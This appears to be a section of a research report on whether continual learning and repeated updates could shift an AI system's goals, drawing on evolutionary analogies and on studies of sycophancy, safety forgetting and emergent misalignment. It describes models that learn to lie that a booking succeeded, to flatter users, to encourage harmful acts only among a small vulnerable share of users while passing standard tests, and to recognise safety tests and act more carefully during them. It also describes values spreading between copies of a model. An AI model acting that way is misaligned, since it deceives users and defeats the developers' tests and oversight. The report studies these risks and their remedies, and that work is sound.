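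The 2022 study *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* puts the lactase persistence variant's advantage at 1.1–1.7% per generation across all regions. If the variant's odds grow by that much every 28 years, its frequency takes about 4,900 to 7,500 years to rise from 5% to 50%. Selection was probably stronger in some regions, and estimates vary widely. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo Mutation* gives 2.5% for Finland and cites an earlier estimate of 9–19%.

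The amount of milk people used did not explain where and when selection for digesting lactose in adulthood was strong. In Britain today, about 92% of people without this trait mainly use fresh cow's milk, with little or no effect on their health. The 2022 study suggests that milk became dangerous to such people during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill. The DNA evidence was 689 times more probable if selection varied with population booms and collapses than if it was constant. For thousands of years, then, most of the correction may have come from occasional disasters.

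Selection could also act fairly easily here, because the change was in how people digest milk and not in what they want. Contraception affects reproduction more directly, so selection should eventually favour people who want children for their own sake, but this would take a long time. Even if an inherited wish for children increased the odds of the genes behind it by 10% per generation, far more than the typical advantage that Akbari and colleagues found, those genes would take about 870 years to go from 5% to 50%. People could change their technology many times before then.

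### A target that moves every generation

Biologists have a model of how fast selection can follow a changing environment. Lynch and Lande published the basic version in 1993, and Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) gives a compact account.

A trait such as body size has a best value, which moves by κ (the Greek letter kappa) in each generation. Individuals close to the best value survive more often and pass on their genes, so the population's average follows it. In each generation, the average closes a share *s* of the gap:

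s = V_G / (V_G + V_S)

V_G measures how much individuals differ because of their genes. V_S is large when selection is weak, meaning that an individual can be far from the best value and still have a good chance of survival. Eventually the average moves as fast as the best value but stays behind it by a steady lag:

lag = κ/s

The earlier model of retraining worked the same way, with a steady shift leaving a steady error. The biological model adds a penalty for falling behind. A larger lag means that fewer offspring survive. If each individual has *b* offspring, the population can no longer replace itself once the best value moves faster than a critical rate of about

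κ_c ≈ V_G √(2 ln b / V_S)

In one example, Bürger and Krall use *b* = 2 and V_S = 10, in units where the trait's non-genetic variance is 1. With V_G = 0.3, the critical rate is about 0.11 per generation, or roughly 10% of the trait's standard deviation (how much individuals typically differ from the average). The table applies their formulas to three rates of change.

| Change per generation (κ) | Steady lag | Surviving offspring per individual |
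|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

A population that started with no lag and faced the fastest rate would look healthy for about 40 generations, because the lag takes time to build up. After that, each generation would be too small to replace the one before, and the population would die out before reaching the lag in the table. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) warn in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* that a species can change steadily and seem to be keeping up while it falls further behind and heads for sudden extinction.

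Pagel and colleagues also tested how much change populations can survive under realistic conditions. They simulated 119,984 populations, basing traits and rates of selection mostly on field measurements. Half were extinct within 141 generations, and only 5.1% survived 240,000 generations of change. They conclude that most species can sustain a change of no more than 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation.

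*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that a population can shrink after a sudden change and still recover, because the best trait value then stays where it is. If the best value keeps moving, a population that falls too far behind has no such chance. Weak selection can also be more dangerous than strong selection, because it lets the population fall far behind before the pressure to adapt is strong enough for it to keep up. An AI might fall behind in a similar way if its retraining penalises small errors only lightly.

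The model assumes that a population shrinks when it falls behind changes in its surroundings, but humans became far more numerous as theirs changed. Kopp and Matuszewski offer part of an explanation. When individuals can adjust during their lives, a population can survive faster change, but selection alters its genes more slowly. People who can make warm clothes are under less pressure to evolve fur. A capable AI might likewise cope so well with new conditions that its developers would see few failures to train on, even if its goals no longer matched theirs.

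The model also takes κ as given, but people increased it themselves. They resemble the bank whose predictions changed its borrowers, except that people created situations that had never existed before.

### A billion steps of learning for each step of selection

Quintin Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from human evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of his 2023 essay on the subject, he attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to an unusual bottleneck.

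An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns disappears when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and selection changes those slowly. Pope estimates that a human brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, a little of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

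AI developers can't make a similar gain by saving learning that was being wasted, because they already put most of their computing power directly into training a model's weights, and they keep the result. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build one learner inside another, give the inner one billions of times more learning than the outer one, leave human values out of the inner learner's objective, and let it run without supervision.

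He also rejects the comparison with training and deployment, because nobody was trained in the ancient world and then moved into the modern one. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it from experience. Modern and ancient people are therefore more like two models trained separately with the same method on different data. On this view too, learning never stops, but most of it happens within a lifetime.

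Pope still thinks AI abilities could grow very quickly, either because AI does AI research or because an AI seeks out data that teach it new skills. He expects these changes to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities and easier to study in advance. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any of the techniques and any of the improvements. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* objects that these two routes to rapid growth are the same mechanisms he says humans used.

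Pope makes a strong case against expecting a jump as large as the human one. But a self-made shift could happen with a smaller jump, as long as the AI changes its conditions faster than developers correct it. An AI might manage that if it could keep what it learned and share it with thousands of copies. The techniques and improvements Pope cites also date from 2023 or earlier, when people did nearly all AI research, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if AI took over that work.

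### The designer who came back after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a story. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests her design in the Africa of that time and adjusts it. The humans do well, so she leaves them alone until 2025.

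When Ev returns, she finds people playing video games and raising puppies. Some take drugs, such as Ozempic to reduce hunger, to change the drives she gave them. Their brains still work the way she designed them to, but she never imagined most of the choices they now have.

Ev's role corresponds to that of AI developers, and a human lifetime corresponds to an AI's training, which in this story never ends. Slow selection plays no part, so Pope's bottleneck cannot explain why Ev is surprised. Byrnes attributes the change to three activities that people repeat:

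1. They come up with new ideas.
2. They keep the ideas that work or make sense.
3. They build further ideas on those.

Each round gives people new options, which bring a new distribution shift. Byrnes expects Ev to be even more surprised if she returns after another 100,000 years, because the process has no natural end. An AI that could do all three by itself would keep creating situations its developers had not foreseen.

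He also argues that ice cream, social media and fentanyl all satisfy human drives more directly than anything in Ev's Africa did. Individuals often resist such things, but over time societies tend to produce more of them. An AI with enough freedom might similarly find unusual ways to satisfy whatever its training had made rewarding.

Ev could have predicted that people who like sugar would make sweeter food, and Byrnes accepts that developers could do better than she did. But he thinks prediction becomes much harder when an AI can invent things its developers have never considered. The story explains well why one round of testing would not be enough. It cannot show how far an AI's goals would drift, because Byrnes chose Ev's methods and had her make no corrections for 100,000 years.

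### Did humans really stray?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment, not of failure as the usual argument holds. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. Most people don't consciously try to spread their genes, but Cannell considers this irrelevant if the genes spread anyway. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, earlier intelligent species might have left ruins, and nobody has found any.

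Critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. One reader of the essay imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than others have, while every copy slightly lowers the number of children that everyone has. The gene would spread through the whole species even if this drove the species extinct. By this standard, a person who could have ten children and chooses to have one is not doing what selection favours. Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, so the exact measure doesn't matter.

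He also admits a problem with using history as evidence. If intelligence had led to human extinction, nobody would be here to discuss it. The survival of one species is therefore weak evidence of how often such a process ends well.

Katja Grace takes a broader view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), in which selection favours anything that tends to exist and keep existing. Humanity might survive for a very long time and spread to other galaxies, which would be a remarkable result for drives that arose among people with stone tools. She accepts that humanity might also destroy itself.

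The best reply to Grace came from a reader who pointed out that survival is useful for almost any goal. If humans survive for a long time, this may show only that they are capable, not that they kept to some original purpose. An AI that survived and spread would count as a success by her standard even if it had abandoned everything its developers wanted.

Cannell and Grace show that drifting from a training target need not end in disaster. But their disagreement with their critics depends on what counts as evolution's goal, and evolution had no intentions. Byrnes makes a similar point about the character Ev. If people replaced DNA with an artificial molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on a goal the story never specifies. AI developers do have intentions, and they could object to an outcome that suited their AI very well.

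### What AI discovered in 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models did not yet combine his three activities to any significant degree, though he joked that this might already be out of date. A model could build on an idea within a single session, but the idea would not last unless developers used it in later training.

He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. Systems such as AlphaProof search for proofs and use a program such as Lean to verify every step. In theory, an AI trained this way can keep improving without new data from people.

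A proof checker gives an AI perfect external feedback on its proofs, but Byrnes argued that nothing comparable exists in areas such as law, military strategy or running a business. Human mathematicians built their subject without proof checkers, by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible and worth pursuing.

Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, it can't identify which of many possible approaches is likely to work. An AI that solves a famous problem probably has some of the judgement that Byrnes considers essential. But a Lean version of the final proof doesn't show how much automatic checking helped the AI during its search.

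A new proof by an AI is therefore good evidence that AI can do the first two of Byrnes's activities, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence of the third, building further ideas on earlier ones, because finding a proof does not by itself change the model's weights, and people still decide which discoveries to publish and use in training.

### Someone can watch

The largest difference between human evolution and AI development is that developers can watch what is happening and intervene. They can read a model's records, stop it, return to an older snapshot or change what they reward. Natural selection has no foresight and acts only through who survives and has children, so it could not delay the use of contraception until its likely effects had been studied.

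They can also act much more often. A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, would make about 35,000 updates in the 20 years between two human generations. Each update could also change the model far more than one generation of selection changes a species.

Byrnes considers supervision the most important objection to his own story, because Ev spent 100,000 years without looking. He has less confidence in testing before release. He has watched people all his life and knows his own mind from the inside, but he has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that keeps learning would be hard to predict for the same reason.

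Supervision works best if people examine each important discovery before the AI builds on it. They could then decide what they think of the new options and tell the AI. Byrnes says people used AI roughly this way when he wrote, because models needed human help to judge ideas and build on them. He doubts this will last. An AI that runs a company has to keep working things out in areas nobody predicted, and it would lose much of its value if it had to wait for a person each time.

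Developers might also be able to give an AI the intended goal directly, which Ev could not do. Ev's humans had no concept of genes, so she could not make them want to spread their genes, but a language model already has concepts such as honesty and human welfare. Byrnes thinks this has some chance of working. However, if people stopped supervising the AI, the goal would have to survive every later change in the AI's ideas, including its ideas about itself.

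Byrnes mentions one alternative that doesn't require anyone to predict the result. People already leave the future to their children without knowing what those children will come to value, and most are content with that. Developers could try to build AIs with humanlike social and moral drives, then accept whatever the AIs decide after learning and reflection. Byrnes does not think that current training methods produce such AIs by default.

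## Can the updates themselves change an AI's goals?

In Byrnes's story, Ev is surprised because she stopped adjusting her humans, whereas AI companies keep adjusting their models. Those updates can correct an AI that has met something new, which is how this report has mostly treated retraining so far, but they can also introduce faults. In *AI 2027*, training itself makes Agent-3's idea of honesty less strict. Composer's habit of making invalid requests came from the same kind of updates that improved its code.

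Safety training is normally one of the last stages before developers freeze a model's weights, so no later training can weaken it. If an AI keeps learning from its work, that training comes after its safety training and could weaken it.

### Three routes to a new goal

Suppose the shop's email AI keeps learning as it works, and thousands of copies do similar work for other companies. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describe three ways in which its goals could change:

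- **The job rewards the wrong thing.** Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty. After release, the AI learns from whatever succeeds at the shop. If customers give higher ratings to an AI that promises delivery dates it cannot know, it will learn to promise them.
- **The AI revises its own goals.** It notices that honesty and helpfulness conflict when a customer asks about a poor product. It decides that helpfulness matters more and saves that conclusion.
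- **Copies pass values to one another.** If the copies share notes or weight updates, one copy's conclusion can reach all the others.

Jobs change people in a similar way. Salespeople often get better at manipulating others, and people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. An agent that kept doing such a job would get steady practice at concealment.

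Subramani and colleagues expect capable agents to reflect on their goals, though they say several other researchers disagree. An agent planning a long task has to evaluate whether each smaller goal is worth pursuing, and it could evaluate its larger goals the same way. Some developers encourage this reflection. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its values and genuinely endorse them.

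One possible result is what Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral rules and end up caring only about total happiness. The change might lead to something admirable, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone. If the AI has lasting memory, such a conclusion can shape everything it does afterwards.

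Values could spread between copies like an infection if each affected copy passes them to more than one other before someone intervenes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an AI a reason to shape later copies. Some chatbot characters have already spread in a similar way through people, by persuading users to share text that recreated the same character in other conversations.

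The case for reflection and for spread between copies rests mainly on argument. There is much more evidence about badly chosen rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

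OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simplified version of the total reward is

R = R_main + w R_users

where *w* is the weight of the users' ratings. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher with users. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer earns more in total, but if *w* is 0.5, the flattering one does. These numbers are invented, but they show how a useful signal can change a model's behaviour once it has enough weight.

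OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory, had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI did not report how much each one contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Automatic tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because the training had rewarded answers that users like.

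By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, rather than train the new version further, it began restoring the previous one, which took about 24 hours and solved the problem. In the three days between the release and the start of the rollback, a company that updated its model every five hours could have made 14 more updates with the same faulty reward.

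### What approval teaches a model

Experiments with simulated users isolate the effect of approval better than the GPT-4o case. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations between these users and its latest version, much as a company would in online training.

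In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users reacted badly when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

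The researchers then changed this second task so that only a small share of users responded well to harmful encouragement. Even at 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, encouraged them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with such users, on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference from the original model.

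Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing general safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training helped in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model talked users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

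No real people took part, and some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. When the researchers rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not cause significantly more harm. But the main result also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion weights.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect in two Llama models trained for user satisfaction. When the truth was unknown, the share of deceptive positive claims rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterward. When the truth was negative, it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

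In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and training made the models more likely to write the kind that won. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The table shows how often another AI found a problem in the models' messages before and after training.

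| Problem | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| False claims in election messages | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Most of these changes are small, and one is an improvement. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from a second training method. It reflects an increase in the Qwen model's rate from 1.7% to 4.8%. The direction of the changes is fairly consistent, but competition for approval did not make these models habitually dishonest.

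The design of the reward also makes a large difference. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour rose substantially when training rewarded a model only for changing people's beliefs. Guidance about strategies, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account made the model better behaved and more persuasive. A company that understands what its reward encourages may therefore not have to give up honesty to succeed.

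### When narrow training has broad effects

Bad behavior that an AI learns on a job is harder to find and train away if it spreads beyond a single habit, as it does in emergent misalignment. El and Zou describe work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on narrow, unsafe data. The models then began to behave harmfully or deceptively in areas the data did not cover. Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training only a tiny set of added weights.

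One possible explanation is that a general disposition to behave badly is simpler to learn than a rule that applies to a single task. If so, learning to exaggerate delivery dates might also make the shop's AI less honest about other things. Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw some of this, since the harmful behaviour their models learned in one task often appeared in others.

The effect does not always occur. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on data containing 2% to 50% misaligned examples. Its overall deception rate was 19% to 25%, no higher than a control model's 25%, and did not rise steadily with the share of misaligned examples. Kaczér and colleagues, whom El and Zou also cite, reduced emergent misalignment by penalising a model for moving away from its original answers, but this made the model perform worse.

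### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Updates can damage safety training even when they don't reward bad behavior. Refusing dangerous requests depends on the same weights as other skills, so a model can lose this ability just as it can lose those skills. Researchers measure the damage with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it once on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems. Afterwards its attack success rate was 66%. They prevented nearly all of this with a method that keeps 250 examples from the safety training, along with the model's original outputs on them. Training then minimises

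error on the new task + λ × (change in outputs on the safety examples)²

where λ sets how strongly the method protects the old behaviour. The attack success rate fell to 0.5%, while the model's score on mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on a longer sequence of tasks: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their remedy uses no safety examples. It measures how strongly each training example would change the weights and keeps only the 20% closest to the middle of the range. The examples that would change the weights most tend to have very short answers, unlike the model's usual style, and they seem to push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

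The two studies used different tests, so the table is for comparing the last two columns and not one study with the other.

| Study | Model and later training | Attack success after ordinary training | Attack success with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Alssum and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, programming | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Alssum and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% |
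| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, four tasks in a row | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Bach and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B, four tasks in a row | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, four tasks in a row | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Both remedies have drawbacks, and neither is complete. The Qwen2.5 model had an attack success rate of 2.1% before this training, so even with example selection it became about five times as likely to comply with harmful requests. Selecting the examples also took 51% more computing. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the new data, Alssum and colleagues' method kept attack success at 2.3% on the mathematics task, but the model then refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

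These experiments used small models and short sequences. Bach and colleagues report averages over the four stages, which do not show whether the damage keeps growing. A model on Cursor's schedule could go through four updates in less than a day.

### Refusals are not goals

A model that stops refusing has not necessarily acquired a new goal. Suppose that after a month of updates, the shop's AI explains how to pick a lock, which it used to refuse to do. It may have become more willing to answer everything, with no wish to help burglars. An AI could also learn to mislead customers to get better ratings while still refusing every question about locks. A test of refusals would flag the first change and miss the second.

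Most studies of safety forgetting therefore show only that updates can erase a trained behaviour, not that they change a model's goals. Evidence about goals has to come from situations where two goals lead to different actions, as in the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues.

The models trained on user approval are a harder case. They treated vulnerable users differently from others, which looks more like pursuing approval than losing a rule. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues let one of these models write private reasoning before it answered, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It may have misunderstood the user's interests, or it may have learned to produce excuses. The researchers could not tell which, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

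### Limits that people can check

Subramani and colleagues consider all three routes much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are bounded if they cannot take the AI arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and readable if people can see what the AI has learned.

If the shop's AI writes "customers prefer a definite date, so always give one" in a text file, a monitoring program can find the note and check whether other copies have it. But if the same lesson is stored as a small change to billions of weights, nobody can find it by inspecting them. Developers could return to an earlier version, but they would first need to know that something was wrong.

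Weight updates can have limits too. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a method with three steps:

1. Choose a requirement that a program can measure, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task.
2. Calculate a range for each weight, so that every combination of weights within these ranges meets the requirement.
3. Train on new data, and move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

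If a weight of 0.40 has a permitted range of 0.35 to 0.45 and an update would raise it to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.45. The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen by an attacker. But the researchers tested the method on programs that sort images and short texts, and in deep networks the calculation becomes so conservative that it can freeze the early layers. Each further requirement can also shrink the ranges and leave less room to learn. Step 1 is the main obstacle to applying the method to an AI's goals, because nobody has a reliable way to score them.

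Storing what an AI learns as text also has drawbacks. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files could copy itself more easily than one whose knowledge is in its weights. Notes may also not be enough for the most ambitious work. Byrnes argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields and build on them for long without changing its weights, because nothing in its pretraining would have prepared it for so much new material.

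Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are fairly unlikely to offer agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public unless competitors do so first. They expect companies to keep such agents mostly for internal research and to release tested snapshots of them.

### Why test results go out of date

A test of a model that keeps learning describes a version that may soon no longer exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to a half-life. If each update has a probability *q* of changing the property that a test measured, the chance that the result has never stopped being true after *n* updates is

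(1 − q)ⁿ

With an update every five hours, a model goes through 144 updates in 30 days. If *q* were only 0.5%, the chance would be about 49% by the end of the month. The value of *q* is unknown and probably differs greatly between properties.

The Initiative imagines how a coding assistant that passes its safety tests could then change by learning from its users, without anyone attacking it. It picks up hacking techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also becomes less willing to refuse, because most people who object to a refusal turn out to be legitimate. It may even learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and be more careful when it sees that style.

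Testing after every update would help, but an AI that learned from the tests could learn to pass them without becoming safer. Developers could switch learning off during tests, though an AI might then be able to use that difference to tell a test from real work.

Months of stored notes cause the same problem even when the weights stay fixed. Developers can make up equally long notes for testing before release, but Mallen doubts that they could reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form during real use. Developers could instead regularly test copies of the deployed AI, which would cost more.

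Continual learning can also undermine precautions taken before pretraining. Some developers filter dangerous information out of the pretraining data, but an AI that keeps learning could acquire it later. A malicious user might supply it in small pieces that each look harmless.

The Initiative proposes a limit on how far a model may drift before it needs new tests, records of what it learns, and separate parts for fixed safety behaviour and new knowledge. It also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. It describes all of these as undeveloped. Checking the mechanisms would take less work than repeating thousands of behavioural tests, but it would test only refusals, not goals.

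### Using updates to improve alignment

The same ability to learn could make an AI safer. If the shop's staff notice that the AI invents delivery dates, the developers could within hours train it to admit uncertainty, and every copy would benefit. This may last longer than adding an instruction, which is what OpenAI first did with GPT-4o. The table separates what people have done from what Subramani and colleagues only propose or expect.

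| Possible benefit | What people have shown | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quick correction of mistakes seen in use | Cursor stopped two kinds of cheating by changing Composer's reward | Correcting a wrong goal, and not just one visible habit |
| Alignment training with every update | Stored safety examples preserved refusals in small models | Daily training in good character for an AI that learns from its job |
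| A clearer view of what the AI has learned | People can read and delete the notes of agents such as Claude Code | Automatic monitors that find dangerous changes of goal in months of notes |
| Better accounts by the AI of its own conduct | No test that Subramani and colleagues cite | An AI that remembers its past actions could explain them more fully, if it is honest |

Quick correction works only on faults that somebody notices. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious. A model that misled 2% of its users and treated the rest well could keep doing so for much longer, and each update would strengthen the behaviour.

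Two studies of repeated alignment training reached different results, probably because their safety data covered different situations. Alssum and colleagues preserved refusals with a few hundred safety examples, which were requests much like those in the later tests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that even large amounts of safety data had little effect. They used general examples that barely covered failed bookings or vulnerable users, and the reward kept favouring the harmful behaviour in those situations.

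If this explanation is right, repeating the same alignment training with every update would protect an AI against forgetting but not against learning misconduct from a job that rewards it. Developers would also have to find situations where the job conflicts with the intended goal, and either add examples of them to the training or change the reward. Subramani and colleagues add that a method that helps an AI learn new skills quickly may not be as good at teaching it better values.
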